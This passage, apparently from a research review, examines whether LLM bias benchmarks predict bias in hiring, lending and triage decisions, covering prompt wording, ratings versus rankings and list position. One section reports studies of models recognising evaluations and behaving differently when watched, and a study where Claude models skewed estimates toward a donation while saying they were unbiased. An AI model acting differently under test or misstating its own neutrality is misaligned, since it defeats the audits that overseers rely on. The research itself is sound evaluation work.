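The highest correlations in more recent work come from studies that change very little between the two measurements. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, tested four open models on the WinoBias sentences in two ways. They checked which occupation the model gave the higher probability as a continuation, and they asked it a multiple-choice question. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. The correlation between the two sets of results was at least 0.94 in every model.

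This correlation is across occupations within a single model. If a model links carpenters with men on the first test, it probably does so on the second, but the least biased model on one test may not be the least biased on the other. The size of the bias didn't always carry over either. Llama 3 70B's average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked it a question. With BBQ questions on other subjects, the lowest correlations ranged from 0.99 for socioeconomic status to 0.42 for nationality, so this small change of format mattered more for some groups than for others.

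Synthetic test cases can also stand in for real ones when the measurement stays the same. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared biases about entities such as politicians, companies and countries in synthetic sentences with the same biases in real text from journalism, tweets, financial writing and fact-checking. The correlations were strong across the models and languages tested. An auditor could reasonably use synthetic sentences to measure these biases, but the correlations are little evidence of how a model would behave on a different task with the same text.

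But two methods of measuring bias can give conflicting results even on identical test cases. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) studied whether six open models used the right pronouns for people, including "they" and the newer pronoun "xe". One method compared the probabilities of different pronouns in a fixed sentence. The other let the model continue the text and checked the first pronoun it wrote. The methods conflicted on 20.2% of the test cases.

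Chance could explain much of the agreement on the other 80%, because two tests that a model usually passes will often agree even if their results are unrelated. On one of the three datasets, the correlation between the two methods ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model and pronoun, so a model's failure on a particular case with one method barely helped predict whether it would fail with the other. Some of this weak correlation is due to noise, because the comparison used one generated text per case and the first pronoun in a text sometimes refers to somebody else.

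A poorly chosen bias metric can fail to predict bias in decisions even when both are calculated from the same model outputs. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) had ten open models judge whether applicants suited a job. They turned each answer into a score and simulated an employer who picks the highest-scoring candidates from a pool of eight. The usual bias metric, the difference between two groups' average scores, had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference in their selection rates. For a second task, essay grading, the correlation was 0.89.

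The résumé scores were bunched towards the top, with a few very low ones. Those low scores can change a group's average a lot without affecting who gets the job, which depends on tiny differences near the top. Cyberey and colleagues got much better predictions from the rank-biserial correlation, which compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in another. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's does. Its correlation with the selection gap was 0.86 for résumés and 0.94 for essays. Some correlation is expected, since the selections depend on the same ordering of the same scores. Still, an auditor who already has the scores can get a far better estimate of who will be selected by changing the formula.

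### From associations to decisions

A test of associations is much further from an application than any of these. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the old association test for chatbots by asking them to pair words with groups, for example "wedding" and "office" with Julia and Ben. It then asked them to make related decisions, such as which of the two should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point increase in the association score, which runs from −1 to 1.

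The researchers linked the two answers by putting both tasks in one prompt, one after the other. GPT-4 could see the associations it had just produced when it made the decision, and may have kept its decision consistent with them. When an employer runs a hiring prompt separately from the benchmark, the model can't see its benchmark answers. Across all eight models in the study, larger models tended to have stronger associations but not more biased decisions, which suggests that association scores may not be a good way to rank models by how biased their decisions are. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning before answering reduced the bias in some models' word associations, so the score can also depend on how the model is run.

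Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, tested the two tasks separately on recent models, using Chilean surnames, some of which signal membership of the elite. In the association test, eight models divided 100 points of probability among universities or schools of different status, given only a surname. In the decision test, the same models scored made-up candidates for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each candidate appeared with an elite surname and with a common one. The table shows how much elite surnames gained on each test.

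| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 |

Gemini had the strongest association but no measurable bias in its decisions, so a model can evidently associate certain surnames with the upper class without favouring them. The association scores in the first column could have led an employer to reject Gemini, though the decision results in the second gave no reason to. Five of the eight models, including Gemini and Claude, passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 standard deviations, which Abdullah X had chosen in advance.

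The study provides much weaker evidence on whether models rank in the same order on both tests. Abdullah X reports a correlation of 0.20 between the tests, using decision effects in raw score points. With eight models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.59 to 0.79. Using the standardised effects in the table instead gives a correlation of about −0.19. The sign therefore depends on the units, which is unsurprising because the decision effects are all so close to zero. A finer comparison, of 80 combinations of surname pair and model, gave a correlation of 0.07.

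The decision task may also have made fairness unusually easy. In the main version, the prompt gave explicit weights for four kinds of evidence, so a surname could have little influence. Abdullah X also tried a version without the weights and found no difference between elite and common surnames that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But that version still used tidy, artificial profiles, scored one at a time.

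### What BBQ measures

Developers usually report a question-answering benchmark rather than a test of associations, and the choice of benchmark can change which model looks fairest. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made a much larger comparison, covering 53 models and 56 benchmarks of ability and safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, then correlated the model rankings on the rest.

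Bias benchmarks do not seem to measure racial bias and gender bias as general traits. If they did, two tests of gender bias should rank models similarly, but the gender questions in one benchmark agreed better with the race questions in the same benchmark than with gender questions in other benchmarks. Answer format had a similar effect across several kinds of benchmark. When Desai and colleagues estimated the influence of subject and answer format together, sharing a format raised the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as much as sharing a subject did. The broad pattern was the same for models released before and after October 2024, so it is not limited to older models.

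BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average correlation, ignoring the sign, was 0.15 higher (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This may be because many BBQ questions, like the one about the book club, leave out the information needed to answer. A model that names one of the people may be relying on a stereotype or may have failed to notice that the answer is missing, and a model that reasons better avoids the mistake in either case.

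DecodingTrust-Fair has nearly the opposite problem. Models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details that include race, gender and education, and they score worse when their predictions differ between groups. A model with more accurate information about real inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse score. Desai and colleagues found that results on DecodingTrust-Fair were more strongly related to results on knowledge benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks, and that the relationship with knowledge benchmarks was negative. Progress in general ability could therefore improve models' fairness scores on BBQ and worsen them on DecodingTrust-Fair without changing how the models treat job applicants.

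Desai and colleagues caution that benchmarks can agree weakly without being badly made, since "bias" may cover several distinct things. They also compared benchmarks only with each other, so their study can't show directly how well any of them predicts hiring decisions. But their findings may explain why the match between BBQ scores and fairness in recruitment in HALF came mainly from the gap between small and large models. Small models reason badly and also made unstable hiring decisions, so a test of reasoning could separate them from large models without measuring bias at all. Among the large models, high ability did not guarantee fairness. Mekky and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 answered 77.5% of one set of medical questions correctly, yet its answers shifted more than any other model's when they added misleading cues. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a commercial model's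 release documents, so a customer comparing two strong models may mainly learn which is better at careful reading.

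## Changes of wording and signs that the prompt is a test

A benchmark's prompts differ from an application's in wording as well as task, and they usually look more like a test. The wording and the resemblance to a test can each change a bias score, so researchers have to rule out both before they can attribute a difference in scores to the task.

### How much wording matters

To measure the effect of wording, researchers run several prompts that ask for the same thing on the same test cases and compare the scores. Even tiny changes can affect the scores. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the model Gopher, measured gender bias by comparing the probabilities of male and female words at the end of sentences like "The nurse was a". Changing "was" to "is" altered the measured bias. Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that simple formatting changes could move a model's accuracy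 at classifying text by up to 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues argued in 2024 that testers should report results over many prompts instead of a single score. Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki found in *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (2024) that the ranking of models by social bias also changed with the prompt.

Some of this variation comes from crude scoring. If the right answer is "B" and a new wording leads the model to write "the second applicant", a program that looks for the letter will mark the answer wrong. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates, and scores varied much less when another language model graded the meaning of each answer. But a grading model also needs a prompt, and in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording only the grader's instructions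 changed the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 by as much as 20 points.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, measured the effect of wording on bias scores in eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They gave each model 200 statements expressing stereotypes and asked whether it agreed, wording the question in five equivalent ways with the same two possible answers. The share of stereotypes a model endorsed varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings, depending on the model. The ranking of the models varied less. With four of the wordings, it was almost identical to the ranking based on the average of all five, while with the fifth, four of the 28 pairs of models were reversed.

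Gan and colleagues also repeated some prompts without changing them, which many studies of wording don't do. When they used three different wordings, 10.5% of the answers changed at least once, compared with 6.3% when they sent the same wording three times. More than half of the apparent effect of wording therefore came from the model answering the same prompt inconsistently.

The same researchers then turned the 200 statements into four types of test, modelled on BBQ and three other bias benchmarks. In nine of the 28 pairs of models, the order of which model looked more biased changed at least once. For five of those pairs, the difference was statistically clear in both directions, which suggests that the type of test affects the order. However, the statistics allowed only for the choice of statements, and each type of test also had its own wording, which could explain some of the reversals.

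Rewording harmful requests can change many of a model's individual answers while leaving its overall score nearly the same. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models from 2024 and 2025. They sent each request in its original English, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of the two languages, and as an indirect or hypothetical question. On average, the models gave usefully harmful answers to between 8% and 13% of the requests in every version, but different requests drew these answers in different versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers to 14.9% of the requests in their original form, and to 27.8% at least once across the five versions.

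Chance can't explain much of this. Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests to two of the other models five times each, and no request that got a safe response the first time later got an unsafe one. Translation into Chinese is admittedly a bigger change than most people mean by a change of wording. The models were also inconsistent on harmless requests, and for 6% to 18% of them, they answered the original version but refused another.

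### Comparing two tasks with one prompt each

Suppose an auditor tests shortlisting with one prompt and finds a callback gap of 2 points, then tests ranking with one prompt and finds a gap of 5. The 3-point difference may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the task. If five wordings of the shortlisting prompt would have given gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, then wording alone can change the gap by 4 points, and the auditor could have found a gap of 5 without changing the task.

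The standard deviation of those five gaps is about 1.6 points. If the ranking prompts vary as much, the difference in gap between one shortlisting prompt and one ranking prompt has a standard error of 1.6 × √2, or about 2.2 points, even with enough résumés to make the noise from them negligible. If the task had no effect, a difference of 3 points or more would still turn up nearly one time in five.

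The remedy is to average over several wordings of each task:

standard error of the difference = standard deviation across wordings × √(2 / number of wordings per task)

With five wordings per task, the standard error falls to 1.0 point. If five ranking prompts gave gaps of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 points, their average would be 6, compared with 3 for the other task. The difference is still 3 points but is now three standard errors, so wording is unlikely to explain it.

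This doesn't require more résumés. The error in a task's average gap has two parts:

variance of the average gap = wording variance / number of wordings + résumé variance / number of résumé pairs

An auditor with 1,000 pairs of résumés can use one wording for all of them or split them evenly among five wordings. With five wordings, the first term is one fifth as large and the second is unchanged. Collecting another 10,000 pairs under one wording would not reduce the first term, just as a longer test cannot remove the interaction between model and task.

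Gan and colleagues demonstrated the gain by simulating 10,000 audits from answers they had already collected, with 200 answers per model in each audit. With a single prompt template, a model's score differed from its score over all 360 templates by 10.6 points on average. When they spread the 200 answers randomly over the templates and statements, the average difference was 1.9 points, and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 20.6% to 4.8%. These templates varied the model's assigned role, the tone and sometimes the task as well as the wording, so an auditor who averages over simple paraphrases should expect a smaller improvement.

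Averaging is less suitable for harmful requests, because someone who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful help about 10% of the time on average across the five versions. That average understates the risk, because a person willing to try all five versions would get harmful help on 27.8% of requests.

### Making a prompt look like a bias test

Researchers who audit employers have long worried that the employers will notice. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), a résumé audit, cites evidence that employers who detect an audit discriminate less while it is going on. To make detection less likely, its researchers sent most firms applications for only one job posting. Language models could also behave differently when they recognize a test, meaning that they state that a prompt is an evaluation or behave as if it is one. If a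 model is more careful when this happens, it will show less bias on an obvious bias test than in ordinary work.

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) examined how prompts that look like bias tests affect the results. They used six open models: Phi-3-small, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B, Vicuna 13B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Every prompt mentioned a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and they measured whether the model associated it with "he", "she" or "they". Depending on the task, the model had to continue a text, associate a word with the attribute, answer a multiple-choice question, or fill a blank in a sentence.

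Gao and Kreiss replaced an unfinished sentence with an explicit question or instruction to make the testing context more obvious, and mentioned gender to make the gender content more obvious. In the association task, for example, the plainest prompt was "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear long hair is". The second version was phrased as a question, the third replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun", and the fourth had both changes. Multiple-choice questions and blanks need an instruction to make sense, so Gao and Kreiss varied only the mention of gender in those tasks.

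They measured the effect by adding up the changes in the probabilities of the three pronouns and halving the total:

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

If "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "she" stays at 30%, and "they" rises from 10% to 40%, the shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, meaning 30% of the probability has moved to a different pronoun.

For most models the average shift was about 0.5, which is large for such small edits. Mentioning gender had the larger effect, with an average shift of around 0.6 in most models, though it hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B. Adding an instruction had a low to moderate effect that varied a lot between attributes. Across models, as the prompts looked more like gender bias tests, "he" became less likely and "they" more likely, with "she" in between. The models very rarely revealed a gender after writing "they", so the neutral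 pronoun wasn't just postponing an assumption about gender.

When Gao and Kreiss repeated the analysis by counting the pronouns the models produced, they found larger shifts than in the probabilities. If the probability of "he" falls from 55% to 45% and that of "they" rises from 45% to 55%, a model that always picks the more likely word switches entirely from "he" to "they", although each probability has moved by only ten points. A test that records choices can therefore exaggerate a small effect of the prompt. Gao and Kreiss also reworded two published gender bias tests to mention gender more openly, and the bias scores shifted and in some cases reversed.

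One weakness of the experiment is that asking for a "gendered pronoun" instead of a "word" makes the prompt look more like a test but also changes the question. Few people would answer the "word" version with a pronoun, so the researchers were comparing the probabilities of unlikely words. Still, a literal reading of "gendered pronoun" should favour "he" or "she", and the models moved towards "they". The models are also small and old, and choosing a pronoun is very different from making a hiring decision.

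Newer models show a similar contrast between an obvious test and ordinary writing. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ten frontier models had to choose between job candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds, and picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. When the models wrote descriptions of imaginary people, the descriptions leaned mildly towards the usual class stereotypes. The forced choice looks very much like a bias test, but it is also a different task from writing a description, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of changing the task.

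### Whether models can recognise tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use. They built on a 2025 benchmark that Needham and colleagues had tried on nine earlier models. The new benchmark has 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, covering both chat and work with software tools. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance.

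The researchers scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model in Needham and colleagues' study had scored 0.83. The 12 models in the new study scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

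In a separate experiment, the models also mistook real use for testing, labelling real coding sessions as tests in about half of their answers. This matters for interpreting Anthropic's report, recounted by Li and colleagues, that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. The model may have got better at recognising tests, or it may have become quicker to suspect one. To tell which, we would need to know how often it voiced the same suspicion during ordinary work.

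A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, and may not act differently if it does. Li and colleagues measured only the ability to recognise tests. Anthropic has looked for an effect on behaviour by examining the internal state of its models during automated audits. As cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these readings linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done. Recognising a test could make a model behave better because someone is checking, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

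The most direct way to check whether signs of a test change a model's behavior is to add a note about testing to an otherwise identical prompt, but the note may also suggest that somebody is watching. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) separates these two effects in a study of refusals in six languages. One version of each prompt has no note, one mentions that the company logs responses to improve its service, and others add that a safety team reviews the responses or that the conversation is a scored safety evaluation. The distinction matters for transfer because an employer's hiring tool may well log its answers too. A model that is careful whenever somebody keeps records could be just as careful there, while one that is careful only during evaluations would not be.

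### Recognising a test or repeating a learned answer

Gao and Kreiss think they can explain their results without assuming that the models worked out the purpose of the prompts. Bias tests and discussions of them are widespread on the internet and presumably in the training data, where questions about gender and pronouns often come with carefully neutral answers. A model that has learned this pattern will answer such a question with "they" without inferring that it is being tested. Gao and Kreiss compare this to image classifiers that identify birds partly by whether the background is land or water.

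Tests of ability provide some indirect support. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models scored lower when the researchers paraphrased the benchmark questions. If rewording only added noise, roughly as many models should have improved as got worse. We would expect this drop if models had partly memorised the original questions, although clumsy paraphrases could also cause it.

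Unfamiliar tasks can also expose faults that standard tests miss. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number or, in another version, below it. Most models gave estimates that leaned towards the good cause, even though the user had asked for accuracy. Claude models often adjusted their figures until they triggered the donation, while repeatedly saying they meant to be unbiased. Yet Anthropic's system cards had described recent Claude models as largely honest. One possible explanation for this contrast is that Betley and colleagues invented the task, so the models are unlikely to have learned a careful answer to it. Another is that the models recognised the standard tests and behaved well on them. The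 result doesn't show which explanation is right.

A model may be more careful on a prompt that looks like a known bias test than on an ordinary request to shortlist applicants, either because it has learned answers to familiar prompts or because it infers the purpose of the prompt. An auditor who wants to fix the test needs to consider both explanations. New wording and new test cases should be enough in the first case, but in the second the new test also has to look like real work, with a plausible job advertisement and applicants who differ in the untidy ways that real applicants do.

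## Rating one candidate or ranking several

Auditors have tested similar language models for bias in decisions about people and reached opposite conclusions. Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) reported that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, while An and colleagues (2024) and Salinas and colleagues (2025) reported that models penalised them. Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found both patterns in the same two models, which preferred women's names when choosing among several candidates but offered women lower salaries when judging candidates one at a time.

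In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) suspected that the audits' design was responsible and sorted the audits by task and by the number of candidates in each prompt.

| Audit | Task | Candidates per prompt | Models | Women and minorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | Yes-or-no decision | One | Claude 2.0 | Favoured |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating | One | 11 models | Favoured |
| An and colleagues | Yes-or-no decision | One | 5 models | Penalised |
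| Salinas and colleagues | Rating | One | 6 models | Penalised |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Choice; salary | Several; one | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B | Mixed |

The table also shows a weakness in this explanation. The first four audits showed the model one candidate at a time, yet two found favour and two found penalties. The two that used ratings disagree, and so do the two that used yes-or-no decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran make the same objection. The four audits also differed in their models, names, applications and wording. The age of the models could matter too, since Gao and colleagues found that older and newer models leaned in different directions.

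Nghiem and colleagues' result is better evidence that the format matters, because the models stayed the same. But both the question and the number of candidates changed, so either could have reversed the result.

### Hiring, qualifications and pay

A model can favor women on one question and men on another, even when both questions are about a single candidate. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models on 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns. Separate prompts, each showing one candidate, asked how qualified the person was, whether to hire them, and what to pay them. The models were about 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, and generally rated women as more qualified. But five of the seven offered women less pay on average. Across all industries, the pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar.

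These experiments come from a 2024 thesis and used models that are now very old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pay gap in a much larger study of five models, some of them newer. The researchers made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had each model play either an ordinary recruiter or a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men. When the same models recommended jobs for the same people, the men's lists leaned only slightly more towards management.

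Part of the pay gap came from wording, because the male versions used words like "decisive" and the female versions used words like "empathetic". In a follow-up with identical descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models when they played the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when they played the senior expert. An employer who wants a model to suggest salaries should therefore test it on salaries, even if it has passed a test on hiring decisions.

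### The same requests in three formats

To isolate the effect of the format, Lukk gave fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same requests for financial help in three formats. The models rated the priority of a single request from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, and divided $10,000 among several requests. The requests were for help with medical bills, rent or education, and were modelled on 1.3 million real campaigns from the crowdfunding site GoFundMe. The claimants' names signalled their race and gender, which produced 600 distinct requests.

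Some lists were transparent, meaning the comparison was obvious. One might contain the same rent appeal four times, signed by Emily Johnson, Aisha Washington, Maria Reyes and Young Kim. In a disguised list, each name came with a different appeal, such as a lost job or a broken-down car. Lukk rotated the names so that, over the full set of lists, each race appeared equally often with each appeal and in each position. A strong appeal therefore couldn't help one group more than another.

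The table shows how claimants from each minority fared compared with White claimants, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers mean better treatment.

| Group | Rating (points) | Ranking (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) | No clear effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to 0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (0.005 to 0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

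Lukk concluded that the format of an audit can reverse the direction of bias. Only the results for Asian claimants clearly show this, and even their rating advantage is barely distinguishable from zero. Black claimants' advantage disappeared rather than reversed, and the ranking penalty for Hispanic claimants could be due to chance. The effects are also small. A penalty of 0.067 positions amounts to dropping one place in about one list in fifteen. Neither task showed a clear gender effect.

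The difference between transparent and disguised lists was more striking when models divided money. When the claimants in a transparent list differed by race, the typical model gave each of the four $2,500 every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of such lists. In disguised lists, the typical model split the money equally only 2% of the time. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 in transparent lists to $121 in disguised ones, and the average gender gap rose from $25 to $102.

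Part of this increase may be noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random variation makes the average larger. This affects models that give different amounts to different appeals, but not models that always split the money equally. If an unbiased model's awards varied by $500 for reasons that rotating the names does not remove, its average awards to White and Black claimants would still typically differ by about $60 over Lukk's 120 disguised race lists.

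The models' decisions also depended far more on why people needed money than on who they were. On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had caused their own.

Lukk scored each model's consistency across the three tasks, and the scores were fairly high, from 0.74 to 0.88 out of 1. The calculation takes the range of each group difference across the tasks, in standard deviations:

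consistency = 1 − average of (largest difference − smallest difference)

If an advantage of 0.05 standard deviations becomes a disadvantage of 0.05, the range is only 0.1, so a model that reversed every difference in this way would still score 0.9. The demographic effects were similarly small, averaging between 0.03 and 0.08 standard deviations per model, and 20 of the 25 differences in the score involve the cause of the claimant's need. A buyer could therefore easily misread a high consistency score as evidence that the direction of racial bias carries over between tasks.

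### Hiring, lending and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal appears in decisions that regulators watch more closely. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the requests concerned job applicants, borrowers or emergency patients. Each of these domains had 12 profiles and used the same 40 names as Lukk. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked lists of four.

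They planned 36 comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and women against men). None was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, for instance, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the callback gap between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points (−0.5 to 0.2).

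The ratings still slightly favoured Black names. The advantage was 0.047 points in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 in lending (0.016 to 0.074), about half the size of Lukk's. There was practically none in triage. The hiring and lending intervals exclude zero before the correction, so Vohra and Ravikiran sensibly don't say there was no advantage. When they reran the hiring ratings on two models with reasoning switched on, the advantage in those models fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

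The evidence on ranking is strongest in hiring. Vohra and Ravikiran collected 600 more disguised lists after seeing their first results, for a total of 750. Black names ranked 0.008 positions better than White ones, with an interval from −0.044 to 0.060. An equivalence test ruled out a penalty of 0.067 positions, the largest that Lukk reported for any group. The smallest detectable penalties were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 could easily have gone unnoticed in those rankings.

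Vohra and Ravikiran's results contradict less of Lukk's FairFund-Bench than they may seem to. Their main planned test and their equivalence test both compared Black names with White names, and Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants either. The clear reversal in his data was for Asian claimants. For Asian names in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated the difference between rating and ranking at −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.29 to 0.24. Lukk's effects suggest a reversal of about 0.1 standard deviations, which is well within that interval.

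Vohra and Ravikiran also reran Lukk's appeals on their own five models. The models ranked Asian claimants 0.064 positions lower than White claimants and rated Black claimants 0.193 points higher. Both effects are in the same direction as Lukk's, but both intervals include zero. Something about charity appeals may produce the pattern, but the data are too imprecise to establish this.

Vohra and Ravikiran also let models give several applications the same rank, whereas Lukk asked for a strict order and counted ties as invalid answers. When ties were allowed, the models tied every transparent list. They also tied every list in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties need not reflect special caution about race. Lukk had suspected such caution because models rarely split money equally between people with different reasons for needing it, but those reasons,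 unlike a hobby, are relevant to the decision.

A model that has to rank four identical applications must base the order on something irrelevant, such as the names or their positions. Forcing an order could therefore have created some of the penalty for Asian claimants, but probably not all of it. Vohra and Ravikiran recalculated the penalty from Lukk's data as 0.050 positions in transparent lists and 0.075 in disguised ones. In the disguised race lists, models tried to give a tie less than 0.1% of the time, so a rule against ties can hardly have affected the results there.

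Together, the studies suggest that recent models' ratings and rankings differ little by race when a name is the only signal of it, and that ratings lean slightly towards Black applicants in some domains. Showing that models generally favour a group in ratings but penalise it in rankings would take much stronger evidence. But an audit of ratings does not rule out a small ranking penalty for some groups in some domains, especially if the employer's prompt forbids ties.

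Vohra and Ravikiran caught a mistake in their own work that could affect any comparison of formats. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 points and those with White names averaged 3.43. This looked like a large bias, but their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with the weaker applications. Under the original wording, the same two sets of applications had averaged 2.96 and 3.39. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect of the new wording was close to zero.

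### Position in the list

Ranking also introduces a bias from the order in which candidates are listed, which cannot arise when each is rated alone. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised lists, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. Position therefore had at least about as large an effect as race or gender, though the difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

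Older models were also sensitive to order. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that listing the same candidates in a different order markedly changed how likely GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were to choose a particular one. Sometimes the label matters more than the position. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that was good at finding the right résumé when it came first in the list, largely because the first résumé was always labeled "A", which the model preferred. Shuffling the labels made it possible to separate the effect of the label from that of the position.

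Auditors rotate the names through the positions so that the effects of position cancel out, but an employer's software may not do this. If it always lists applicants alphabetically, people near the start of the alphabet could gain every time, which would create a racial gap wherever surnames and race are related. A bias audit that fully rotates the names would miss this gap. The employer could reduce it by ranking the applicants several times in different random orders and averaging the results.

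### Choosing between two applicants

Choosing between two applicants is the simplest form of side-by-side ranking. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) compared it with scoring in 18 models. They wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. To signal ethnicity and gender, they added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, such as Mandarin and robotics for a Chinese man.

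In the comparison task, the model chose between a résumé with these details and the same résumé without them. In the scoring task, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers measured how often each group received the top score for a job. The gap between the best- and worst-treated groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 in the scoring. The first figure is a difference in how often candidates were chosen and the second is a difference in how often they received the top score, so their similarity means less than it would if they measured the same thing.

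The order of the ethnic groups broadly carried over, with Chinese and Caucasian candidates doing best on both tasks and Indian and Malay candidates doing worst. The gender order only partly carried over. Men did better than women in all four ethnic groups when the models scored résumés, but Indian and Malay women did better than men from those groups when the models compared candidates. An audit of scores would therefore have misidentified which sex was disadvantaged in the comparisons for those two groups. Some of the differences may reflect skills rather than identity, since an employer could reasonably value robotics experience.

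Tan and colleagues also report how far the model departed from ideal treatment on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.70 for scores and 0.20 for comparisons. These figures aren't comparable because the ideal for scoring is that every version of a résumé ties for the top score. A version that gets 89 when another gets 90 therefore counts as a complete miss.

Age bias carried over better in *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026). The paper studied ten open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The models chose which of two applicants to interview. Graduation dates signalled whether an applicant was under 35 or over 45, and names signalled race and gender. Each prompt ran ten times with the applicants in each order, which cancelled any effect of position.

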